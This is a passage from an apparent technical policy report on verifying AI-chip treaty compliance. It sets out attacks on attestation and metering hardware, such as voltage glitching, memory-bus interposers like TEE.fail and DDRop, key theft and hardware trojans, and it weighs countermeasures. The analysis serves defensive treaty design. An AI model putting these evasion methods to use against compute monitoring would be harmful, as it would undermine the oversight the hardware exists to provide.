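They read out the whole boot ROM and the keys needed to decrypt the next stage of firmware. They also pointed out that a small implant could repeat the attack at every startup. Hackers had already made such implants for the Nintendo Switch, which uses the previous Tegra chip. Nvidia confirmed that fault injection affected the X2 and earlier chips, and said that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures.

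### A security processor for servers

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked the security processor in AMD's Epyc server chips, a small separate core that starts the machine and holds the keys for signing attestations. This processor is more like a verification block than the Tegra is, because it sits inside a large data-centre chip and is used partly to show remote customers that the machine's owner has not interfered with their work.

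At start-up, the boot ROM loads AMD's public key from external memory and compares the key's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with a copy in the ROM. Buhren and colleagues replaced AMD's key with their own, signed their own firmware with the matching private key, and dropped the voltage during the comparison. They used a $30 microcontroller and a $12 device for rewriting the memory.

Each attempt took just over three seconds, most of it spent waiting for the machine to restart, so the equipment made about 1,100 attempts an hour. With tuned settings, between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts succeeded, depending on the chip generation. The average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 to 46.5 minutes. Successes came unevenly, so an attacker could wait much longer.

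The attack worked on all three Epyc generations then on the market. It let Buhren and colleagues replace the firmware that protects customers' virtual machines and decrypt a virtual machine's memory, while the attestation would still look genuine. They also extracted the secrets from which the chips' attestation keys are derived. An attacker can extract these secrets from a chip bought for the purpose, then use them to sign false reports on any computer.

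AMD tied its newest attestation keys to the firmware's version number, so that a key stolen through an old bug would stop working after an update. This does not stop an attacker who has defeated the boot check, because they can label their own firmware with the highest possible version number, 255. The chip then releases a secret from which the attacker can calculate the keys for every version.

Buhren and colleagues suggest deriving the key from a hash of the firmware. If the chip accepted an attacker's code, that code would receive a different key than the genuine firmware does, and an inspector would reject its signatures. The attacker would have to make the chip hash the genuine firmware and then run something else, which is probably harder than changing the result of one check. A verification block should work this way, even though the inspecting side would have to register a new key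 for each chip after every update.

The low cost of these attacks should worry a treaty's designers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places voltage glitching within reach of well-resourced non-state groups, and the AMD attack suggests that a skilled individual could manage it. Ansari also argues that a state's physical attacks do not scale to thousands of chips, which is plausible for microprobing and ion-beam editing. But the AMD attack's microcontroller fits inside a standard server and, with minor changes, could run the whole attack alone. A state that developed such an implant could install copies in thousands of machines. An inspector who opened a server might find the added wires, but would find nothing on a machine that only used a key stolen from another machine.

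### Data-centre accelerators

No comparable attack on the boot check of a data-centre AI accelerator appears to be public as of December 2026. This is weak evidence that the accelerators are secure, because they are expensive to experiment on and much of their start-up process is secret. Nvidia has known about the problem for years, so its recent accelerators may be much harder to glitch than the Tegra X2. But their size and power consumption are not enough to protect them. Epyc processors are also large and use a lot of power, but their security processor has a separate supply line from the main cores, and the attackers could disturb that line alone.

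Rowhammer attacks use software alone to cause memory errors, accessing some rows so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused such errors on four Nvidia workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. They took control of the host computer through one of these cards, even with error correction switched on. They produced no errors on newer GDDR6 cards or on the GDDR6X and HBM2 cards they tested. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reported that earlier attacks had also failed on GDDR7.

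### What a second check is worth

An obvious defence is to run every check twice. Suppose a disturbance defeats a single check once in 1,000 attempts, and the attacker makes one attempt a second. The average wait is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the attacker must defeat two independent checks in the same attempt, the chance falls to 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, and the average wait rises to about 12 days. A third independent check would raise it to about 32 years.

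If one disturbance defeats both checks, the wait falls back to 17 minutes. This could happen if the chip runs the same few instructions twice in quick succession and a single voltage drop covers both. Partial dependence between the checks also shortens the wait. If the second check fails in a tenth of the cases where the first one does, the average wait is under three hours. The attacker can also send two separately timed pulses. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* cites researchers who used several glitches in one run to get past the start-up code of a common microcontroller.

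The success rate of 1 in 1,000 can also rise as the attacker learns. The Tegra attack went from two successes in about eight hours to one every few seconds. An attacker who could defeat each check once in ten attempts would get past two independent checks in 100 seconds on average. A state that needs only one key can also attack many machines at once, and with 100 machines the 12-day wait for a first success falls to about three hours.

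Slowing the attempts down is as useful as making each one less likely to work. If the chip waited a minute to restart after a failed check, defeating two independent checks would take nearly two years on average instead of 12 days. But the chip would have to keep a record of the failure through a power cut, and the attacker would try to disrupt that record too.

Programmers can also represent "yes" and "no" by long, very different bit patterns, so that a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. They can keep a running count to confirm that the program went through every step. These defences take extra time, but they can work against any kind of disturbance. The Tegra researchers saw most of them in leaked source code for a revised version of the older Tegra X1, but the X2 did not use them.

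A hardware detector can monitor the supply voltage and shut the chip down if it drops suspiciously. Nvidia has patented a design in which circuits on one supply line monitor another. Buhren and colleagues call this approach promising, but warn that some pulses might cause errors without triggering a particular detector. They see little value in encrypting the commands to the voltage regulator, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator onto the chip would make voltage glitching harder but would not prevent electromagnetic attacks.

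### Ten thousand checks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch takes redundancy much further by scattering thousands of security blocks across an AI chip. Each block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers up. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the licence issuer, which signs it. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance. Every operation the block permits uses up some of the allowance, and when none is left, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The owner cannot reuse a licence because each one matches a single random number.

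Petrie argues that this design reverses the attacker's usual advantage of needing to find only one weakness. The attacker has to defeat nearly all of the blocks, because a few that stay locked could spoil the whole computation. Each block needs only about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them take up 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

In Petrie's design, a block that accepts a false licence keeps its allowance until it is used up, so an attacker could open the 10,000 blocks gradually. If all of them had to fail in the same attempt, and a pulse had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any given block accept a false licence, the odds would be one in 10^30,000 and the attack would be hopeless. A pulse on a shared supply line would also hit many blocks at once.

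At one pulse a second, half the blocks would be open after about 12 minutes, and all 10,000 after about 2.7 hours on average. If each allowance covered a day's work, the host state would lose only about a tenth of the chip's time to the attack. This rough calculation favours the attacker because it assumes that one supply line feeds every block and that the pulses never crash the chip. A crash would reset every allowance to zero. Nobody has measured how often a real block would fail.

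Petrie proposes two countermeasures that would help a great deal. The first randomises when each block makes its critical checks. If that made each pulse 100 times less likely to work on a given block, an attacker would need about 11 days to open all the blocks and would gain one day of computing. The second gives each block a glitch detector that resets the block's allowance. Suppose the detector catches only 1% of pulses, while 0.1% of pulses open a closed block. Each pulse would then be ten times as likely to close an open block as to open a closed one, so on average only about 9% of blocks would be open at once.

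Against supply pulses, the detectors matter more than the number of blocks. If the attacker found a pulse that no detector registered, the blocks would start to accumulate again. Having many blocks is a better defence against a laser or an ion beam, which has to attack them more or less one at a time.

### Weaknesses the blocks would share

The blocks would be far from independent if they were all copies of one circuit. A mistake in the licence-checking logic would then be present in every block on every chip, and one attack could unlock them all. This would be a class break, an attack that takes little effort to repeat on every unit of the same design. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip, with different signature methods and physical layouts, and some blocks that use no cryptography. This is a good answer, but someone would have to design and audit each version.

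The random number generators are another possible common weakness. With 128 truly random bits, a repeated number is so unlikely that old licences are useless. But if an attacker could manipulate the supply voltage or temperature so that only 20 bits varied, there would be only about a million possible numbers, and an attacker with enough old licences could reuse them. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block, which would help as long as the same disturbance did not affect them all.

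Another version replaces the random number with a counter. Each time the block uses a licence, it permanently changes one bit of its memory, and the next licence has to match the new count. Changing the bit takes a high voltage, which would probably come from a charge pump (a circuit that raises voltage) shared by several blocks. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might disable this voltage source. The block would then accept the same licence repeatedly, unless it confirmed that the count had changed before adding to its allowance. If several blocks share the source, one attack could defeat all of them.

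The small processor that would carry licences to the blocks is a less serious problem, because an attacker who took it over could delay or misdirect licences but could not sign new ones. The issuer's private key is a much bigger risk, because anyone who stole it could license every chip that accepts its signatures. Petrie proposes limiting the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

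### Is there room for glitch detectors?

Ansari writes that a budget of 40,000 transistors for a block "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors, cryptography that always takes the same time to run, and random masking, which hides secrets from someone measuring the chip's power use. Ansari bases this on how much circuitry such protections need in smartcards and payment terminals, but does not calculate a new total.

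The doubt looks justified for the detectors. Petrie relies on a published signature circuit of just under 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. That leaves roughly 4,000 transistors for the allowance counter, the random number generator, the essential logic and any detector. But constant running time and masking protect secrets, and Petrie's main design stores none on the chip, so only the backup designs that hold secret keys would need them.

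The chip has room for larger blocks. Tripling each one to 120,000 transistors would bring the total for 10,000 blocks to 1.5% of an H100's transistors. False alarms could be a harder problem. An AI chip's power draw can change abruptly with its workload, and a sensitive detector might flag an ordinary voltage dip as an attack. If each detector gave one false alarm a year, a chip with 10,000 of them would have about 27 a day, and each time the affected block would stop working until it received a new licence.

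## Attacks on the server around the chip

The server around an AI chip supplies its power, its network connection and often the date. The server's main processor (CPU) loads the chip's programs, feeds it data and passes on its reports. A host state could leave the chip untouched and attack these other parts, which are usually cheaper, easier to replace and less well protected.

### What an Nvidia attestation covers

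Nvidia's confidential computing feature shows how much an AI chip can depend on the CPU. Nvidia publishes few details about the feature, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how it works on an H100 by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents.

The feature needs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts to keep out the server's operator. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The virtual machine holds the AI program and its data, configures the AI chip, and sends it work over an encrypted link. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the virtual machine therefore defeats the AI chip's protection too.

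*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement for Nvidia's newer chips in which a remote party has to check two signed statements, one from the CPU and one from the AI chip. The CPU's statement identifies the software in the virtual machine, and the AI chip's statement covers that chip's identity, firmware and settings. Suppose a treaty allowed only training programs that accurately counted their operations. The inspecting side would learn which program was running from the CPU's statement, not the AI chip's. An attacker who could forge the CPU's statement could therefore run any program and still present a genuine statement from the AI chip.

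A meter built into the AI chip would avoid this problem, but it would still depend on the rest of the server. If the chip takes the date from the server, the host state can supply a false date and keep using an expired licence. A monitor on the network card detects only the traffic that passes through that card, so the host state might evade it by installing a second card. An attacker can also inject faults through the power supply.

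Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine and rewrite its firmware remotely. In October 2026, Nvidia and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that compromised infrastructure could affect an AI model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). Eclypsium has an interest in this result because it sells protection against such compromise, but Nvidia's participation makes the result somewhat more credible.

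A state could also attack the inspectors' connection to the server. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could silently divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying messages between machines, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

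### Listening to the server's memory

A CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory modules, because an operator could attach a device to the wires in between. But Intel's and AMD's server processors produce identical encrypted output whenever they write the same data to the same address with the same encryption key. An eavesdropper cannot read the data directly but can see when a value recurs. If the values depend on a secret key, the pattern of repeats can reveal that secret key.

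In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this weakness to steal keys from current servers. They disclosed the attack in October 2025 and presented it at a leading security conference in 2026. Their main tool was an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The equipment cost under $1,000, and they say hobbyists could build it from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and some organisations relying on trusted execution environments had argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory.

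The attacker must also control the server's operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). That requirement might stop a visitor with a few minutes alone in the server room, but a host state already controls the operating systems on its own servers. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three to about 15 minutes.

Chuang and colleagues attacked machines with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and extracted the key each machine uses to certify its attestation keys. The machines had Intel's best security rating, "UpToDate", so the attack did not depend on a missed update. The key let the researchers sign a false attestation for any software on any computer. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

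AMD's Zen 5 processors have a newer defence that hides encrypted memory from the server's operating software, but it does not hide the signals on the wires. Chuang and colleagues used those signals to extract a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. They do not report stealing AMD's own attestation key. Intel's attestation keys pass through the server's main memory, so an interposer can reach them. A verification block should always keep its signing key inside the chip, never in outside memory, even encrypted.

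Chuang and colleagues also defeated Nvidia's attestation without attacking an Nvidia chip. They forged the Intel part of the evidence and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, accepted the combination even though their workloads ran without protection.

A treaty could make it harder to borrow another chip's attestation. If the inspecting side kept a register of every AI chip and required each one to report, the host state could not use one chip's attestation for two machines at once. But it could still pair each chip's genuine attestation with a forged CPU statement that named the wrong program. To counter that, the inspecting side would also have to register which CPU belonged with which AI chips. The host state would then need to steal a key from every server whose work it wanted to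 hide.

### Who the vendors are defending against

AMD and Intel both replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Intel said the research did not change its position.

This is a reasonable policy for an ordinary cloud service, where the customer chooses the operator, signs a contract with it and can sue if something goes wrong. Chuang and colleagues reply that many deployments use these products so that users do not have to trust the operator. One of their examples is BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, which processes millions of dollars in value each month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. A treaty would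 also rely on the hardware in place of trust in the operator, which would be a state.

The vendors' position is also less clear than their replies suggest. In its white paper on TDX, Intel claims some defence against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, including capturing and modifying its contents. The only attack it explicitly excludes is replay, in which an attacker makes the processor accept old contents as current. Yet *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists replay among the tampering that the hardware detects. If specialists can misread the limits of these products, treaty negotiators could too.

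The threat model that Gu and colleagues set out for Nvidia's feature covers an attacker who has physical access to the server and can watch and alter traffic between the CPU and the AI chip, rewrite the AI chip's firmware, and unplug the chip. It excludes an attacker who opens the package to probe its internal connections or the memory stacked beside the processor, because Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The difficulty and the risk of losing chips will not deter a host state that has chips to spare. Such a state also has much to gain, because code and data have to be unencrypted in the AI chip's memory while the chip works on them.

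The wires between AI chips are also exposed on some servers. Chutes, which runs a confidential computing service on Nvidia hardware, writes that traffic between Hopper-generation chips (the H100's generation) crosses the circuit board unencrypted. An attacker would have to tap the board to read it, and Chutes says that Nvidia excludes this attack from its threat model too. Blackwell systems encrypt the traffic.

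The threat model also leaves out denial of service, since whoever controls a server can always switch it off. That is another reason for the regular all-clear signals that Petrie and Aarne suggest.

Research on verifying AI models has inherited these assumptions. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of large generative models, assumes, as is normal in this field, that the attacker controls the server but that Intel's TDX processor and Nvidia's H100 are trustworthy. A host state with TEE.fail's equipment could break TDX, and the scheme's attestations would then prove very little.

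### Making the server read old data

An interposer can also change what the processor reads. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small, cheap interposer that drops chosen writes to memory. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were new. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The attack interferes with confidential virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers. On Intel TDX, it also let the researchers forge attestations.

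DDRop would suit a covert adversary better than TEE.fail. Earlier interposers for this type of memory needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which an observer might notice. DDRop is a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

An attack that discards writes to the server's memory would be particularly dangerous to a meter that kept its running total there. If the attacker discarded each update, the total would stay the same while the chip kept working. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe this kind of failure, though they did not test a meter. To prevent it, the monotonic counter would have to be inside the protected chip.

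Intel offers an optional integrity mode (Intel 2026). The processor stores a short check value with each block of memory and recomputes it when reading the block back. The check value depends on the encrypted data, its address, a secret key and some status bits, so the check detects data that an attacker has altered or moved. But none of these inputs records when the processor wrote the block, so an old block put back with its old check value should still pass.

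### A root secret stolen by software

An attestation key kept away from the memory modules can still be stolen if the chip protects it poorly. AMD's Epyc processors hold their keys in a separate security processor, and researchers reached those keys with a voltage glitch, as the last section described. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the underlying secret from an Epyc Milan processor using only software. Milan is the third Epyc generation and the first with SEV-SNP.

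AMD's version-specific attestation keys come from a secret random number, the root seed, stored in permanent fuses on each chip. At start-up, the chip hashes the seed repeatedly, with more rounds for older firmware, and each version's signing key comes from the resulting value. Version numbers run up to 255, so version 11 receives the seed after 244 rounds and version 10 after 245. Version 11 can compute version 10's value with one more round, but version 10 cannot compute version 11's because the hash is practically impossible to reverse.

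To get the root seed, Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses but had not properly blocked it from changing them, which gave them two ways to recover the seed. They loaded the altered firmware through the server's management controller, so they did not have to open the machine.

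AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on later firmware. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second step needed no action because it depended on the first.

Updating the firmware does not protect against the machine's owner. Shen and Qin explain that the permanent start-up code on a Milan chip does not prevent a return to old firmware. An owner can therefore reinstall a vulnerable version, take the seed, and sign reports that falsely list the newest version.

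Shen and Qin demonstrated the theft only on Milan, but XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP that can forge valid attestations. It misdirects the security processor's memory traffic while the machine starts up. A locked cabinet or a sealed server would not stop either attack if the host state could still install firmware and send commands, so a verification block needs a narrow, well-audited interface as well as a strong enclosure.

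Shen and Qin recommend that chip designers add write protection to the fuses and derive each key from the firmware's contents, which Buhren and colleagues had also suggested after their glitching attack. These changes are sensible for new chips but would not repair the Milan processors already in use.

### Encryption that does not repeat

The most direct defense against TEE.fail is memory encryption that produces a different result every time, even for the same data at the same address. Intel's earlier trusted execution environment for personal computers worked this way. Intel dropped this method on servers to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, according to Chuang and colleagues.

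Keeping track of the changes is difficult. The processor needs a version number for each block of memory, which it updates with every write. With 64-byte blocks, 512 megabytes of memory requires about 8 million version numbers and 1 terabyte about 17 billion, far too many to keep on the chip. The processor therefore has to store them in outside memory, where an attacker could restore old ones. To prevent that, it can arrange check values in a tree and keep only the top on the chip. Reading one block may then require several extra reads to check the branches above it, which slows the machine down.

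This repair would be valuable to a treaty because it does not depend on the operator's honesty. The tree of checks would also expose the old data that DDRop leaves behind. Changing the encrypted result each time would not expose that data on its own, so a treaty's technical standard would have to require both.

But a hardware fix will not come soon. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for one. Software can avoid some of the leaks in the meantime, though The Hacker News (2025) reports that such countermeasures are likely to be expensive. A verification block would be easier to protect than a whole server because it has little data to store and could keep most or all of it on the chip.

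### Proving where a machine is and who runs it

Most practical responses since TEE.fail try to keep attackers away from the machine. Ordinary attestation does not help with this, because it shows what software a processor is running but looks the same whether the processor is in a guarded data centre or a garage. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes the same gap in Nvidia's attestation.

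Sakurai's scheme adds a certificate from the organisation that runs the machine. The organisation signs each processor's unique identity number. A remote party first checks the normal attestation, then confirms that the organisation has signed that processor's number. This defeats an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a processor whose number no trusted organisation has signed. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

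Intel has proposed a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsement. AMD lets cloud companies replace a chip's attestation key with one that AMD issues to the company, so that a report shows which company's cloud it came from. A third approach, Data Center Execution Assurance, compares the CPU's attestation with evidence from a second security chip or a virtual version of one. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that this approach can also check the server's underlying software, which Intel's proposal does not.

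Another option is a list of approved machines. The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of organisations that rely on trusted execution environments, sends people to confirm that a particular provider has a particular processor, then records the match in a shared register. This is slow because someone has to check each processor.

Blockchain networks have largely accepted that they need this sort of control. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, found that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to, rather than admitting anyone with a valid attestation.

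All these measures assume that the attacker and the operator are different people. Sakurai states this assumption explicitly, excluding anyone who can physically reach the trusted organisation's own machines. A host state can reach them. It could take the key from an endorsed server in a declared data centre and forge that server's reports. The forged reports would pass every check, because the processor would be on the approved list and in the right building, and the operator's certificate would be genuine.

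A state could tamper with servers it does not own by ordering the private operator to cooperate and keep quiet. The Ritual developer's review gives the example of US national security letters, which demand records and usually forbid the recipient from disclosing the demand. The US government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. The letters are better evidence that a government can impose secrecy than that it can make a company fit interposers to its servers, a much bigger demand than one for records. But a state determined to evade a treaty would probably have stronger powers than these over companies on its own territory.

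The usual commercial deterrent would also be weaker for a state. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the review, argues that no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business. A state has no customers to lose and can punish whistleblowers, though it might still fear the diplomatic consequences of exposure.

Operators can also undermine an endorsement after they have signed it. Flashbots points out that a dishonest operator could move an endorsed machine elsewhere without resetting its identity, and the machine would keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expired or was revoked. Flashbots fairly describes these schemes as a snapshot of the supply chain, since they record who was supposed to have the machine when someone signed for it.

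Lists would still be somewhat useful if inspectors compiled them from delivery records and their own visits. The host state could not then use keys from processors it had bought elsewhere, and would have to attack machines that inspectors knew about and might examine. Inspectors would also need to know that nobody had opened a server since their last visit, which might require enclosing the whole server, not just its AI chips.

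## Hardware trojans inserted in design, manufacture or transit

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuit during design, manufacture or delivery. The attacks covered so far start with an honestly built chip that the attacker has to compromise. A trojan spares the attacker most of that work, because the chip arrives with the weakness already in it, behind any enclosure meant to protect it.

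Either side of a treaty could plant a hardware trojan. A host state might want a meter that undercounts, while a state that supplies chips to a rival might want a circuit that leaks the rival's data or shuts the chips down. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014) that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice, so most of what is publicly known comes from trojans that researchers designed.

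### Trigger and payload

Most trojans have a trigger, which detects a rare event, and a payload, which then does the harm. Until the trigger fires, the chip behaves normally and passes its tests.

Suppose a verification block counts a chip's operations, and a trojan compares the data passing through the chip with a secret 64-bit number. When the number appears, the trojan makes the block record only one operation in ten. Under a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 operations, a training run of 9 × 10^26 would be recorded as 9 × 10^25, and the chip would sign that total with its genuine key.

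Testers would almost certainly miss this, because they would need about 585 years to try every 64-bit number at a billion a second. But the host state chooses the programs and data that run on its chips, so it could put the number in a training file. A second number could restore accurate counting before an inspection.

A supplier that wants to disable chips in a foreign data centre has a harder job, because its signal must come from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that if monitoring devices have no internet connection, nobody can easily send a message to many of them at once. But some verification hardware would need regular licences or updates, and a supplier that helped issue them could hide the signal in them.

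A dishonest chip designer may not need a trojan. Baker and colleagues warn that the designer could state false performance figures for its chip. If a meter counts clock cycles and inspectors convert them into operations using a falsely low speed, every total will be too low.

### From licensed blocks to the loading dock

Chip companies license many parts of a design from other firms as ready-made blocks. They use software to combine these with their own circuits and produce a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every part. A foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon wafers. Other companies may then test the chips, package them, mount them on boards and ship them.

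| Stage | Who could insert a change | How far it would reach | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks | The supplier or one of its engineers | Every chip that includes the block, possibly from several companies | Buyers, if they receive readable code |
| Chip design | The chip company's engineers, or the maker of its design software | Every chip of that design | Colleagues who review and simulate the design |
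| Layout files and masks | Anyone who can alter the files on the way to the foundry or inside it | Every chip printed from those masks | The chip company, if it compares finished chips with its own files |
| Fabrication | The foundry | One wafer, one batch or the whole output | The chip company, by the same comparison |
| Testing and key loading | The test company | The batches it handles | A second laboratory that repeats the tests |
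| Packaging and board assembly | Packaging and board companies | The batches they handle | Inspectors with a reference unit to compare |
| Shipping | Carriers, customs officers or an intelligence agency | Individual shipments | The recipient, if seals or serial numbers do not match |

Changes made at the early stages affect the most units, and for AI chips they could affect most of the world's supply. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia as the dominant designer and TSMC as the dominant foundry.

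Such a change might be hard to keep secret. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that altering the masks of an existing chip normally takes several layers of sign-off and leaves a paper trail, so many people would know. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, assumes that one employee with access to the layout files could swap small parts of the circuit, and that normal production would carry the change through. Neither account is based on a test. Sign-off rules probably stop many lone insiders, but they help little if a government has ordered the people who sign to cooperate.

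*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates the threat from different groups of conspirators on a scale of 0 to 10. The threat is 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines the circuit blocks) all collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. The paper considers the designer more dangerous than the manufacturer because the designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a very rare trigger for the trojan, whereas the manufacturer has to add circuitry that inspectors might see.

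The scale only ranks the threats. The argument about manufacturers is also weaker than it looks, because some trojans add no circuitry.

Rekhi and colleagues treat testing as another critical stage, since a corrupt test company could pass chips it should reject. Secret keys are often loaded into chips soon after testing, and anyone who copied them at that point could forge reports without a trojan. A verification block that generates its own key avoids this risk if its random numbers are unpredictable.

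Rekhi and colleagues also say that nobody can insert a trojan into a packaged chip. That is broadly true of chips with fixed circuits, but programmable chips remain vulnerable after shipping and even during use, as Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2023) point out in *Trojan awakener*. A developer who built a guarantee processor from an FPGA to save time would take on this risk.

An attacker can also add a part to the board without altering the chip. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing implants and sending it on. This method reaches few machines at a time. A host state would not need to intercept the equipment, because it is delivered to that state.

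### Trojans that add little or nothing

Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. Becker and colleagues showed that changing the dopant type in a few existing transistors can turn a working circuit into a trojan without changing the wiring. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, they said the trojan would resist most detection methods, including detailed optical inspection and comparison with a known good chip.

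Trojans made by altering a chip's dopants may be detectable. Dorschel and colleagues note that some electron microscope methods can reveal dopants, although they expect good images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to get.

Becker and colleagues' main example was the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. They worked on the design and did not suggest that Intel's own chips contained a trojan. The generator's output stage holds two random 128-bit values and produces the random number by encrypting one with the other as the key (Becker 2013). The trojan fixes the key and most bits of the other value. The output still looks random because it is encrypted, but an attacker who knows the fixed bits has to guess only the remaining ones.

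An attacker who alters a chip's random number generator can choose how many of its output bits stay random. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test, and its output passed NIST's tests for random numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*. With 32 random bits, the generator would have only about 4.3 billion possible outputs, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. If a verification block made its signing key from such an output, whoever planted the trojan could work out the key and forge the block's reports. The trojan needs no trigger, and the meter itself would still measure correctly.

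In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) designed a trojan that a foundry could add to a chip. Its trigger is a tiny analogue circuit that gains a little electric charge each time a chosen wire switches. In normal use, the charge leaks away. A program written to switch the wire very rapidly makes the charge build up faster than it leaks, and the trojan then changes a stored bit, which can give that program full control of the processor.

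Yang and colleagues had working chips made with this trojan, which fitted into the empty space that most layouts contain. Checks on the digital design would not find it, because the foundry adds it later. A circuit that monitors for suspicious bursts of switching can detect this kind of trigger, and researchers have built one into a 130 nm test chip.

Heat could also trigger a trojan in 7 nm chips. Transistors of that generation warm themselves enough to shift the voltage at which they switch, and researchers have designed a trojan that responds to this shift. A host state could easily use either kind of trigger, since it decides what its chips run and how heavily it loads them.

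### The H20 dispute and the two fears

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator's announcement cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips but gave no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later its chief security officer wrote that they contained no kill switches or spyware either.

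Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter for China, because Nvidia would have denied planting a backdoor whether or not it had done so. It did have good commercial reasons not to plant one, since it could have lost customers everywhere if the backdoor were discovered. A verification block would openly do some of what the regulator objected to, so a state that distrusts an ordinary H20 would want to examine the block very closely.

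The inspecting side has the opposite worry, that a state which helped design or make the block built in a way to bypass it. In an agreement between the United States and China, China would worry that American chips might be used to spy on it in its own data centres and might undercount in American ones. The United States would have similar doubts about chips that China designs and makes for itself.

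Petrie and Aarne's design goals for the flexHEG require that it contain no backdoor for surveillance or control and no intentional flaw that lets insiders escape its rules. Intentional flaws are probably harder to rule out than backdoors. A designer could make one signature check slightly easier to glitch than the others and, if an auditor found it, call it a mistake.

### What an open design leaves unchecked

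Both sides could search the flexHEG's open-source design for such flaws. According to Ansari, flexHEG's proponents recommend basing the guarantee processor on an existing open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Open designs also attract scrutiny, and one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees described a laboratory that does about 90% of its attack testing on open-source hardware because it is much easier to study.

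Even if a design is published, the inspecting side has to establish that the layout implements it, with no added analogue circuitry, and that the finished chips match the layout. It could try to confirm the layout by rerunning the design software, but Baker and colleagues warn that this may produce a different layout each time, and that modern chip design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

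Even a perfect copy of an open block might be a decoy that sits on the chip without controlling anything. Auditors therefore need to see how the block connects to the rest of the chip, but the manufacturer may regard those connections as a trade secret. Baker and colleagues add that malicious start-up firmware could report itself as genuine, so inspectors might also have to image the memory that holds the firmware.

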